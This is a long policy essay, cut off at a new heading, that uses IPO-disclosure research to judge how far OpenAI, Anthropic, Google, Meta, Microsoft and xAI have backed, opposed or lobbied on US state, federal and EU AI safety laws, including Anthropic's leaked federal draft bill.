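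Hanley and Hoberg (2011) studied how companies handle news that arrives while they are preparing to sell shares. Their sample covers 1,623 IPOs, of which 165 led to class-action suits over disclosure within three years. A company usually amends its prospectus several times as investors react to the proposed price. If the price changed a lot but the text hardly changed, Hanley and Hoberg inferred that the company had probably learned something and left it out.

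Companies that made few voluntary revisions had average first-day returns of 46.6%, compared with 32.6% for the others, and investors were more likely to sue them. Companies tended to put bad news in the prospectus but were more likely to leave out good news, which might have helped competitors. Those that left out good news sold their shares especially cheaply. Studies of established companies often find the opposite, with managers publishing good news and withholding bad news.

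Legal liability is a plausible reason for the difference. If a company hides bad news during an IPO, its shares will probably fall when the news comes out, and investors can then sue over the omission and their losses. Underwriters named in the suit can lose money and business, so they also have reason to insist on disclosure. A developer that conceals a safety problem from lawmakers has much less to fear unless the law requires it to report the problem, as California's SB 53 does for serious incidents.

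### Good causes and political money

A developer that advertises its support for safety rules before an IPO resembles a company that advertises its environmental record. Researchers usually classify such matters as environmental, social and governance (ESG) issues. Fenili and Raimondo (2021), in *ESG and the Pricing of IPOs*, measured how much of the text in S-1 filings was about these issues for 783 US companies that went public between 2012 and 2019. Companies with more ESG text underpriced their shares less, but they also had lower valuations.

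Fenili and Raimondo describe the lower valuations as more precise, but there are less flattering explanations. Investors may have expected these companies to give up profit for good causes, or companies with bigger problems may have had more to explain. Counting words cannot show which explanation is right, or whether a company later did what it said it would.

A much larger study, *How Mandatory ESG Disclosure Affects IPO Underpricing* (2024), covers 17,891 IPOs in 40 countries. After a country made ESG disclosure compulsory, first-day returns fell by about 23% on average. But these rules bind everyone, so we can learn little from this result about companies that disclose voluntarily. The study also cites research by Thomas and colleagues, who found that companies with better environmental ratings were more likely to increase pollution to meet short-term earnings targets.

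Companies also often start spending on politics shortly before an IPO. Twitter filed its first lobbying report in October 2013, about two weeks before its planned listing. Facebook began its political spending within the year before its IPO, and Google started lobbying at a similar stage in 2004. It is therefore fairly ordinary for an AI developer to lobby more before it sells shares, and the increase doesn't show which rules the developer wants.

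Investors seem to like political spending. Gounopoulos and colleagues found that a company that spent 10% more on lobbying and campaign contributions underpriced its shares about 2.5% less. The sums were small, with a median of $71,500. The researchers found too little evidence to say that companies gained by meeting useful people or avoiding lawsuits, and concluded instead that underwriters valued politically active companies more highly. *Nonmarket Signals* (2017) similarly found that, among 180 IPOs, companies that invested more in political activity performed better.

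But investors may be wrong to be reassured. A later paper, *Corporate political activism, information transparency and IPO compliance costs* (Gounopoulos and co-authors, 2023), notes that political activity may encourage opportunistic behaviour, although it also brings more scrutiny from regulators and the public. *Corporate Political Connections and the IPO Process* (2015) found that politically connected companies inflated their earnings more before the offering, yet underpriced their shares less.

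These studies are thin evidence for judging AI developers. They measure how much companies wrote about good causes, how much they spent on politics or whom they knew. None of them covers whether a company called for stricter regulation of its own products before an IPO, what investors thought of it, or whether the company kept supporting regulation afterwards. The political studies cannot distinguish a company that lobbied for a safety rule from one that lobbied against it.

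### Owners who keep their shares

Founders can keep their own shares, which is more convincing than talk. In 1977 the economists Hayne Leland and David Pyle pointed out that this leaves most of a founder's wealth in one risky company. A founder who knows the company is good has more reason to accept that risk.

Suppose a good company is worth $100 million and a bad one $60 million, and investors cannot tell them apart. They value a company at $100 million if its founder keeps at least a certain share of it, and at $60 million otherwise. If the required share is half, the founder of a bad company can sell the other half for $50 million, which is $20 million more than that half is worth. If keeping half is as unpleasant for the founder as losing $5 million, the founder is still $15 million better off pretending the company is good. The table shows what happens when investors expect founders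 to keep more.

| Share the founder keeps | Bad founder's gain from overpriced shares ($ millions) | Burden of risk for either founder | Bad founder's net gain | Good founder's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 5 | +15 | +35 |
| 80% | 8 | 12 | −4 | +28 |
| 90% | 4 | 16 | −12 | +24 |

If investors expect founders of good companies to keep 80% of their shares, only those founders will do it. Both kinds of founder would bear the same risk, but the founder of a bad company could sell only the other 20% at an inflated price. The founder of a good company would still own 80% of a business worth $100 million and, even after accounting for the risk, would be better off than if they had sold the whole company for $60 million.

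Consistent with this, Boone and colleagues found that insiders at companies that redacted contracts sold their own shares more slowly than insiders elsewhere. They suggest that the slower selling helped assure investors that the missing details were valuable secrets and not bad news. Lang and Lundholm similarly found that disclosure rose most when existing shareholders were selling, so it helps to check who is selling when a company discloses more than usual.

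A company can also pay a respected underwriter or auditor to vouch for it. In Hanley and Hoberg's 2010 study, wording particular to the underwriter was associated with more accurate pricing only when the underwriter had a strong reputation, presumably because such a bank has more to lose if the prospectus is wrong.

All these signals are about what a company is worth. A founder who keeps every share may be confident that the company will make a lot of money, but founders can be that confident whether or not they are committed to safety. Keeping shares for many years does give a founder a reason to prevent an accident that would ruin the company, but not to prevent harm to other people that would never affect the share price.

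## Which AI laws have the developers backed, opposed and spent money on?

In December 2026 Charlie Bullock, a senior policy director at the research group LawAI, wrote that Anthropic's leaders had always been good at saying sensible things about AI safety laws, and that it was time to judge the company by its actions. Amodei replied with a post of more than 2,200 words, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026). He defended Anthropic's record bill by bill. Several other developers took positions on the same bills, so outsiders can examine their records in the same way. For each endorsement, it matters whether the bill's outcome was still uncertain, what the bill required beyond the company's existing practice, and what amendments the company had already won.

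### Requests without a bill

On 16 May 2023 Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the United States should consider licensing the most capable models, and suggested a new agency to do it. Amodei, who testified in July, asked for testing and auditing. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, also backed licensing before the Senate that September. Fortune (2024) later wrote that Altman's plea made many people suspicious of regulatory capture. His proposal committed OpenAI to very little, since Congress had no licensing bill close to a vote. After a year of hearings, Congress had mostly given up on acting before the 2024 elections.

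Two years later, in May 2025, Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a model's release would be "disastrous", The Washington Post reported. In September 2026 OpenAI changed direction again and asked Congress for mandatory rules, including evaluations of models before deployment (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). Models became far more dangerous from 2023 to 2026, so the last change may reflect new facts. The 2025 change is harder to explain that way, but it fits the politics of the time, because a new administration that disliked AI regulation had taken office.

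### SB 1047

California's SB 1047 was the first bill to force the developers to take a position. It covered models that cost more than $100 million and took an enormous amount of computing to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan and be able to shut a model down. The state attorney general could have sued developers that did not comply.

Most of the industry opposed the California bill. Meta wrote to lawmakers that it would "deter AI innovation in California", and Google wrote that it would make the state "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, Local News Matters reported. OpenAI wrote to Governor Newsom to oppose the bill, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic split over new AI law targeting catastrophic risks*. Microsoft's position was less clear. A Microsoft lobbyist told The Nation (2024) that the company was officially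 neutral but preferred a national law, while The Markup (2024) listed Microsoft with Meta and Google among the companies that sent lawmakers lengthy letters.

Companies could also oppose the bill through trade associations. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* found that every major AI company, including Anthropic, either was lobbying against the bill or belonged to a group that was. It added that a trade group's members don't necessarily agree with everything it does.

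In July 2024 Anthropic sent a "support if amended" letter about Senator Scott Wiener's California AI bill. Its main request was to drop what it called "broad pre-harm enforcement", which would have let the state penalise a developer for poor precautions before any harm occurred. Anthropic wanted the law to work mainly by holding developers responsible after a catastrophe, with the quality of their safety plans counting for or against them. Wiener then revised the bill, based partly on Anthropic's input, and removed a planned government body to oversee AI, according to THE Journal's *Anthropic Offers Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024).

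On 21 August Amodei wrote to Newsom that the benefits of the bill's new version probably outweighed its costs, but that Anthropic was not certain of this. The state Senate had already passed the bill by 32 votes to 1, and the Assembly had until 31 August to act (Axios, *The controversial California AI bill that has divided the tech world*, 2024). The Assembly passed it on 28 August, but it was less certain that Newsom would sign it.

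Elon Musk endorsed SB 1047 on 26 August, saying that he had advocated AI regulation for more than 20 years (Fortune (2024) reproduces the post). The bill would have applied to xAI, and there is no sign that Musk had won any amendments. But he was suing OpenAI, and xAI was trying to catch up with it, so he may have backed the bill partly because OpenAI opposed it. His post came two days before the Assembly vote and probably made little difference to the result.

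Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. According to a later analysis by the California State Assembly, he agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill was not based on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading.

### Amodei's account of SB 1047

In his December 2026 post, Amodei wrote that he had expected a veto unless at least one large AI company was "at least neutral", and that all the large companies hated the bill far more than they hate legislation in general. So he wrote several alternative structures for the bill and discussed them with its sponsor. He and Anthropic's lawyers turned one into a formal proposal, and he wrote most of the letter requesting the amendments. He also called the governor to repeat Anthropic's position.

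Parts of this account match what journalists reported in 2024, when Anthropic's letters and Wiener's revisions were public. Only Amodei and a few others can confirm the phone call or his motives, and he was answering a critic when he described them. Some readers thought the account made Anthropic look worse, and asked why the head of a private company should be designing American laws.

If Amodei's account is right, he thought Anthropic's support might decide whether the bill was signed. The cost of that support depends on which version of the bill he was backing. Suppose he expected it to raise the chance of a signature by 25 percentage points, and that being believed was worth $40 million to the company, as in the earlier audit example. If the original bill would have cost an uncommitted firm $200 million, endorsing it would have cost that firm $50 million on average. That is more than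 the $40 million gain, so the firm would not have endorsed it. If the amendments cut the bill's cost to $60 million, the average cost of endorsing it falls to $15 million, and an uncommitted firm would have endorsed it too.

These invented numbers illustrate a real problem. The same amendments made the bill more likely to pass and less burdensome for Anthropic. Anthropic may have sincerely thought that enforcement before any harm was bad policy, and a bill that no company can tolerate may never become law. An outsider who sees only the amended bill and the lukewarm letter cannot tell whether Anthropic acted for these reasons or to reduce its own burden. Anthropic deserves some credit for backing a bill that its main rivals were working to defeat, when staying silent would have been easier.

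### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

After the veto, Wiener wrote a milder bill, SB 53, which relied on disclosure. Anthropic endorsed it on 8 September 2025, days before the legislature's deadline, and was the first large AI company to do so, KQED reported. Newsom signed it on 29 September.

Anthropic (2025) said that the bill's requirements "would formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". The company already published a safety policy and a system card for each model. The new obligations included reporting serious incidents to the state within 15 days and giving it confidential summaries of the risks from models used inside the company. Complying would cost a developer like Anthropic almost nothing extra at first.

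Anthropic argued, however, that without a law, competition would give developers growing reasons to cut back their safety programmes and disclose less. If so, SB 53 most constrains a firm that plans to stop publishing once nobody is paying attention, and endorsing it is a small commitment to keep publishing. But late amendments weakened the bill. They cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill. A developer with $5 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in less than two hours. The amendments also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and kept the assessments of internally used models out of public view. The analysis doesn't attribute these changes to any company.

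On 12 August 2025, OpenAI published a letter to Newsom that warned against a patchwork of state rules but did not name SB 53. OpenAI (2025) asked California to treat developers as compliant if they had a safety agreement with a federal agency or had signed the European Union's code of practice. OpenAI had already done both, so under its proposal California's law would have required nothing more of it.

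Anthropic was the only frontier developer to endorse SB 53 before it passed. Two industry associations, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it, and three more, including TechNet, opposed it unless lawmakers amended it. Meta called it a positive step after Newsom signed it. By June 2026, five months after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI (2026) listed it among the state laws it supported.

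New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course. When the legislature passed it in June 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark complained that it was too broad and might hurt smaller companies. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought it closer to SB 53 and reduced its penalties. She signed it in December 2025, and Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed it. By then their support could not change the outcome, and both companies already had to meet most of the same requirements in California.

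An OpenAI spokesperson later cited the company's collaboration with lawmakers in California and New York as evidence of its support for safety laws. Calling the August letter collaboration is generous. OpenAI may have changed its mind, and its late support is still useful to other states considering a similar law, but they can infer little from it about whether OpenAI would accept a stricter one.

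### A liability shield in Illinois

In April 2026 OpenAI backed an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would have limited developers' liability for catastrophes. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reports that a developer would not be liable if its model killed or seriously injured 100 or more people, or caused more than $1 billion in property damage, provided the developer had published a safety plan and had not caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly. The protection extended to cases where a model helped someone make a biological or nuclear weapon. The bill included no way to enforce the safety plans.

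Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that the bill set the bar very low, because the law typically ignores the state of mind of whoever causes harm through a highly dangerous activity. Gabriel Weil of Touro University called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible". OpenAI replied that the bill reduced the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses have the technology.

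Anthropic opposed SB 3444 and supported SB 3261. SB 3261 would have required developers to publish plans for public safety and child protection, set up a system for reporting incidents, and made developers liable if a model caused a child severe emotional distress, injury or death.

Experts thought SB 3444 was unlikely to pass, so Anthropic gave up little by opposing it and earned some easy praise. OpenAI's support was no more likely to change the law, but it reveals more. Hardly anyone would back a liability shield for good publicity, so OpenAI probably wanted the protection.

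Illinois instead enacted SB 315, which requires yearly audits of whether developers follow their own safety guidelines. The audits go beyond what the companies were doing voluntarily, but each developer still writes the guidelines it is audited against. OpenAI had announced its support by 3 June, before the governor signed the law in July. Amodei believes Anthropic played a key role in getting it passed.

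### Massachusetts divides the companies

A proposal in Massachusetts goes further. The state Senate passed it in July 2026 as part of a larger economic development bill, which as of August still needed approval from the House and the governor, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Split as Massachusetts Pushes Nation’s Toughest AI Safety Rules* (2026). Outside organisations would evaluate the dangers of each developer's models every 120 days, using their own guidelines instead of the developer's. They would publish their findings, but the state could not use them to halt development.

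Anthropic supported a state AI safety bill that Google and OpenAI opposed, The Information reported in *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. OpenAI had given its reasons in July, when Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, urged states to keep to the common core of the California, New York and Illinois laws. He warned of "policy creep" and argued that highly technical reviews belong with federal experts, who have more resources and access to classified systems.

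Lehane's argument has some merit, because a state agency would struggle to judge whether a model could help build a bioweapon. But Massachusetts would have left that judgment to outside specialists. Also, OpenAI already had to meet the core requirements that Lehane wanted states to keep to.

Anthropic risked more by taking this position than it had with any earlier one. The proposal had passed one chamber but could still have failed, the new duties were substantial, and two of Anthropic's largest competitors opposed it. Having to publish an outsider's findings every four months would be especially unwelcome to a firm with something to hide. The main reason to doubt Anthropic's motives is that it may expect to do better than its rivals in these evaluations, in which case the bill would also help its business.

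Amodei says that Anthropic has also promoted bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah and Louisiana that are stronger than SB 53. OpenAI announced on 9 September 2026 that it supported four California bills, including one to create a framework for independent safety assessments and another to set standards for AI auditors, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*. California's legislature finishes its session at the end of August in even-numbered years, so the bills were presumably already awaiting the governor's decision.

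### Should federal law override the states?

The developers disagree more sharply about federal preemption of state AI laws than about any safety requirement. In March 2025, when 741 AI bills were pending in the states, OpenAI proposed that the White House replace "overly burdensome state laws" with a voluntary partnership between government and industry, according to Fortune (2025). The proposal would have removed state rules without adding federal ones.

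Republicans in Congress then tried to ban states from regulating AI for ten years. The Financial Times reported in June 2025 that lobbyists for Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon were urging the Senate to approve the ban. Amodei publicly opposed it that month, saying AI was moving too fast for such a ban. He asked instead for a federal rule requiring developers to publish how they test their models and reduce the risks, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

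The margin was so wide that no single company's opposition can have decided the outcome. But the House had already passed the freeze when Amodei wrote, and few people expected it to be defeated so heavily. Opposing it also put Anthropic at odds with an administration that buys AI and controls chip exports. A firm not committed to safety would have had little reason to start that dispute, unless it thought customers or staff would reward it.

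The administration continued to pursue a national AI framework. President Trump signed an executive order on one in December 2025, and the White House sent Congress recommendations for a law in March 2026, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that combined safety rules with a three-year preemption of state laws (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

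By then OpenAI had moved some way from its March 2025 position. It now wanted state laws preempted only if they covered the same frontier risks as a comprehensive federal framework, and only once that framework was in place. Anthropic had also said, when it endorsed SB 53, that federal rules would be better than a patchwork of state laws. The two companies' stated positions are therefore fairly close, but they differ in what each would accept as a replacement for state law.

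### Europe's code of practice

The European Union's AI Act already binds companies that sell general-purpose models in Europe. In July 2025 the EU published a voluntary code of practice that gives developers a recognised way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed all of it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

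Signing is weak evidence of commitment, because a company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show its compliance another way. Meta's refusal is a little more informative. The company gave up an easier relationship with European regulators to avoid the code's requirements, so it presumably found them burdensome. The others may have found them easy to meet, since they already published their own safety frameworks.

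### Three bills in Congress

Obernolte, Trahan and others introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. It called for independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk under uniform national standards, with heavier duties for larger developers (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

On 15 September Lehane said OpenAI supported parts of the bill, including the audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that this was the first time OpenAI had backed a federal requirement for outside audits. The day before, *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) had described OpenAI as the most supportive company in separate bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee.

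Congress was not close to passing an AI bill. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. By endorsing only parts of the bill, OpenAI also left itself free to oppose the rest. Still, it endorsed the audits earlier in the process than it had backed SB 53 or the RAISE Act, and Illinois's audit law would not apply until 2028.

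That autumn, Anthropic contributed a draft bill of its own, which leaked in October. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

By December Congress had stronger options. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares a revised FRONTIER Act with two new proposals, the MONITOR Act and a draft of the SAFE AI Act. All three would let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. MONITOR would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. SAFE would place government evaluators inside the companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. The comparison does not include any developer's position on the three bills.

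Each company has made statements that will be awkward if it opposes these bills. SAFE resembles what Amodei says he wants, which includes embedded evaluators, a waiting period to slow AI self-improvement, and pacing. MONITOR resembles the licensing that Altman and Smith asked for in 2023. The revised FRONTIER Act keeps the audits OpenAI has endorsed but lacks the preemption the company wants in exchange.

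In his December post, Amodei argued that a law letting a regulator block releases could turn out to be lax, because a regulator that never has to justify its decisions in court may apply lower standards than one that does. The argument is plausible, but it would also suit a developer that didn't want anyone to be able to block its releases.

### Money for elections

In August 2025, investors and executives launched Leading the Future with more than $100 million in commitments. It is a network of political committees that opposes strict AI regulation. Its main backers are the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which owns a stake in OpenAI, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million in 2025. That November, the network chose its first target, Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress.

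Brockman's $25 million donation was personal, and OpenAI did not fund the network, so the money should not be counted as the company's own lobbying. It is still relevant to judging OpenAI's support for regulation. OpenAI welcomed the RAISE Act a month after the network targeted the Act's sponsor. The network's advertisements to New York voters therefore conflicted with what lawmakers heard from OpenAI.

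Meta has spent its own money on state elections. In August 2025 it set up a committee for California elections and gave it $20 million. In September it set up another, the American Technology Excellence Project, for races in other states. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta was preparing to spend $65 million on state politics that year. State politics was a sensible choice, because state legislators wrote every frontier safety law the United States has so far.

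On 12 February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Two former members of Congress, a Republican and a Democrat, lead the group. Amodei describes the donation as part of an effort to counter the anti-regulation coalition and names Leading the Future as the opponent.

Anthropic could easily afford the donation, which was about 0.005% of the $380 billion valuation it announced the same day. But a company that only wanted a reputation for safety could have gained much of it for free by endorsing bills, and would have had little reason to help elect people who might write stricter ones. The donation is therefore decent evidence that Anthropic wanted more regulation than the alternative on offer, but poor evidence of why. Representative Thomas Massie, a Republican, replied to Amodei's post with a six-step list of how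 an industry comes to control its regulators. The first step was chief executives writing laws, and the second was funding politicians.

### Federal lobbying

Companies must report what they spend on lobbying the federal government. These disclosures show that the newer developers' spending has grown quickly but was still far below Meta's at the end of 2025.

| Federal lobbying ($ millions) | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
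|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.26 | 1.76 | 3.0 |
| Anthropic | 0.28 | 0.72 | 3.1 |
| Meta | 19.3 | 24.4 | 26.3 |

Google and Microsoft each spent more than $10 million on lobbying in 2024. All three older companies also lobby about privacy, competition, taxes and many other issues, so only part of their totals concerns AI. Anthropic's spending more than quadrupled in 2025, the year it opposed the freeze on state laws, while OpenAI's rose by about 70% as it asked for relief from those laws.

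### The companies compared

The table shows positions that the companies or their leaders took in public, except for the lobbying on the ten-year freeze, which the Financial Times reported. A dash means a company made no prominent statement of its own.

| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | Microsoft | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (2024) | Opposed | Cautious support after amendments | Opposed | Opposed | Officially neutral | Musk supported |
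| Ten-year freeze on state laws (2025) | Had asked for relief from state laws | Opposed | Lobbied for it | Lobbied for it | Lobbied for it | – |
| EU code of practice (2025) | Signed | Signed | Signed | Refused | Signed | Signed safety chapter only |
| SB 53, California (2025) | Sought a way around state rules; supported it once in force | Endorsed days before passage | – | Welcomed after signing | – | – |
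| RAISE Act, New York (2025) | Welcomed at signing | Criticised early version; welcomed at signing | – | – | – | – |
| SB 3444, Illinois liability shield (2026) | Backed | Opposed | – | – | – | – |
| SB 315, Illinois audits (2026) | Supported before signing | Supported; says it played a key role | – | – | – | – |
| Massachusetts evaluations (2026) | Opposed | Supported | Opposed | – | – | – |
| FRONTIER Act, first version (2026) | Supported parts | Circulated its own draft | – | – | – | – |

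Most of the endorsements in the table are weak evidence of a commitment to safety by the test of pivotal support. OpenAI supported SB 53 only after it was in force, and both OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the RAISE Act when it was already certain to become law. Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 is somewhat stronger evidence, because Newsom had vetoed the previous bill and no other large developer was in favour, but the law required little that Anthropic wasn't already doing.

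Anthropic's support for the Massachusetts evaluations seems most likely to have involved a sacrifice, followed by its opposition to the ten-year freeze and then its support for SB 1047. Musk's endorsement of SB 1047 ranks somewhere near Anthropic's because he asked for no concessions, but xAI has done little since to build on it. OpenAI's support for federal audits would rank higher if the company endorsed the revised FRONTIER Act without preemption.

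Google, Meta and Microsoft have not publicly backed any American bill in the table while its passage was in doubt. Silence alone is weak evidence about their commitment to safety, and Google in particular has many other businesses to protect from regulators. But Google and Meta also fought SB 1047, and Meta has since spent tens of millions of dollars on elections for the lawmakers who will write the next such bill.

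## Do the developers ask for the same rules in private as in public?

Most of the positions compared so far were public, so customers, staff and investors could hear them as well as lawmakers. In a private meeting with congressional staff, a developer can ask for milder rules than it has called for in its essays, without expecting those other audiences to find out. If its private requests are weaker than its public ones, that is strong evidence that some of its public support was for show. A private request for stricter rules is good evidence of commitment, because the company gets no publicity for it.

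The risk of exposure discourages developers from asking for milder rules in private than they support in public. It is a stronger deterrent for a developer known for supporting strict rules, which would lose a lot of trust if caught, than for a company that nobody expects to favour them, which would lose very little.

Private requests don't always reveal what a company wants either. It may ask for less than it would like because it thinks Congress will pass nothing stronger.

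### The leaked draft

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes a 37-page document with a lawyers' confidentiality notice on every page. It was last edited on 29 September, 17 days after Amodei's first essay on pacing. Anthropic's name appears nowhere in it, and Rijo treated its origin as unconfirmed, but Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, had acknowledged the draft within days of the leak. The draft was unfinished, with an empty section for findings, three possible titles and blanks for some of the penalties.

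The draft made the Commerce Department the regulator and covered models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. The largest developers, identified by a $500 million revenue test, would have to publish safety plans, report dangerous incidents within days and pay independent evaluators to assess their models every 180 days. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the department.

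The Commerce Department could not block a model by itself. It would have to persuade a federal court in Washington, which could initially suspend the model for 45 days. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the danger would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. It would also have to threaten more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. No other agency or official could suspend a model.

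The draft would also have overridden state rules on safety disclosure, incident reporting and outside evaluation. Hashim notes that this would have displaced California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. States could have kept their laws on matters such as child safety and privacy, but their legislatures and courts could not have suspended a model because of catastrophic risk.

### How far was it from the public position?

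The fairest comparison is between the draft and the framework Anthropic (2026) published in June, because Cimino described the draft as a translation of that framework into legislative language.

| Matter | Published framework, June | Leaked draft, September |
|---|---|---|
| State law | Overridden only in narrow areas, in exchange for a strong federal law | Overridden on disclosure, incident reporting and evaluation; states also barred from suspending models over catastrophic risk |
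| Evaluators | No financial ties to the developer; a rating and assignment system to stop developers shopping for lenient ones | Register with Commerce and certify themselves; developers may pay them if the fee doesn't depend on the result |
| Blocking a model | Government has authority to block risky models | Commerce must win a court order |
| Liability | Compliance gives no immunity | State common law on liability survives, according to Cimino |

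The gap on state law is narrower than it first looks. The framework already listed evaluator licensing and closely related reporting duties among the functions that federal law might take over, so a careful reader in June could have expected Anthropic to accept some preemption. But the framework made this conditional on a strong federal law, and the draft's critics thought the federal rules were too weak to justify what states would lose.

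The draft departed most clearly from the framework on evaluators. The Decoder reported in June that Anthropic wanted a rating and assignment system so that developers could not pick the most lenient auditor. The draft set no standards for evaluators and did not require them to be licensed. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

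Under the draft, a court deciding whether to block a model would have to consider how the order might harm the developer, its users and the public, but the draft didn't tell it to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. The court would also decide every question without deferring to Commerce or the evaluators. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He thought it would probably make a court order against a dangerous model harder to get than it is now, because it ended the option of seeking one through the states.

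Nat Purser of AVERI objected that the draft fixed the rules in place. Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so once states had lost their powers, only Congress could tighten them. Fixed rules are hard to defend for a company that expects AI to change radically within a year or two.

The draft improved on the state laws then in force. SB 53 requires no regular outside evaluation, and Illinois's audits don't start until 2028. Hashim also preferred the draft's provisions on company security, models that escape control and AI that automates AI research to those in the FRONTIER Act, the House bill introduced in July. But he judged the draft much weaker overall than that bill, which already included a similar override of state laws.

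The draft also casts doubt on Anthropic's support for the Massachusetts evaluations, because the federal text would have overridden a state law of that kind. If Anthropic's staff had thought there was a 30% chance that such a federal law would pass before the Massachusetts rules took effect, the expected cost of supporting those rules would have been 30% lower than it looked.

### Anthropic's reply

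Cimino answered the critics in a long post, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and disputes point by point in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that congressional offices had wanted to see Anthropic's framework as a bill, and that the company had shared the draft with a few of them. The draft left out some things Anthropic wanted, he said, partly because the ideas in Amodei's pacing essay were so new that staff were still working out whether they could become legal text.

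Cimino conceded the most on state law. He wrote that preemption should be "scalpel-like" and promised to revise the wording to make it clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's capacity to shut down a model. He added that some members of Congress were reluctant to pass any AI law that didn't limit regulation.

He conceded less on the government's power to halt a model. He called that power substantial and argued that courts should guard against its abuse by applying a meaningful standard, though not one so high that the government could never meet it. He compared the procedure to how courts handle urgent workplace and chemical hazards. Mowshowitz, who writes about AI policy, replied that those are ordinary dangers, whereas a mistake with a frontier model might be impossible to undo. He wanted the government to halt a model first and argue in court afterwards.

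Cimino also wrote that the draft would not replace the government's other national security powers. This is hard to reconcile with the clause that bars any other agency from suspending a model, unless those powers work by means other than suspension. He defended the casualty and damage thresholds by saying they were copied from California's, but agreed that it was probably time to revisit them.

### Five principles and an unread draft

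Six weeks later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five elements that he thought any effective federal law should contain:

1. Risk assessment requirements for developers.
2. Testing and auditing.
3. Embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors with little or no human involvement.
5. Pacing across the industry.

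The list includes embedded evaluators and pacing, ideas from the September essay that Cimino's team had still been trying to turn into law. On state law, Amodei wrote that a federal bill should be "primarily" a floor and that states should be free to go further in most areas. He also wrote that companies should remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with the law. Mowshowitz strongly agrees with him on both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026).

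This position gives states more room to regulate than the leaked draft did, and somewhat more than the June framework. But the principles are an outline, and Anthropic had also published a respectable outline in June. Bullock complained a week later that the company should now be judged by its actions.

According to 凤凰网, Amodei's reply of 7 December described the draft as an attempt to put the framework into legislative language because some congressional offices had asked for it, and said that it was not even a first draft of a bill. He took responsibility for two mistakes. His team had packaged the language so that it looked like a complete bill, and the preemption clause was too broad. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) adds that he thought the team had gone beyond its task, and that Anthropic's position on regulation had not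 changed.

He also said that he had never read the text, because it was not a serious attempt to pass a bill. If it had been, he said, he would have read every word twice, spent weeks in Washington talking to members of Congress and probably published the text.

This may well be true, but it doesn't help the company much. Congressional staff could not have known that the chief executive had not read the draft his company gave them, and one of their offices could have introduced it. If Amodei's essays and his staff's drafts can differ this much without his knowledge, his essays are a poor guide to what Anthropic asks for.

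Bullock held Anthropic to the same standard as the rival House proposal. In July, *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) had called that proposal the best federal framework yet for frontier AI safety, but judged that its sweeping preemption would make it harmful overall.

### A bargaining draft, a mistake or a true preference?

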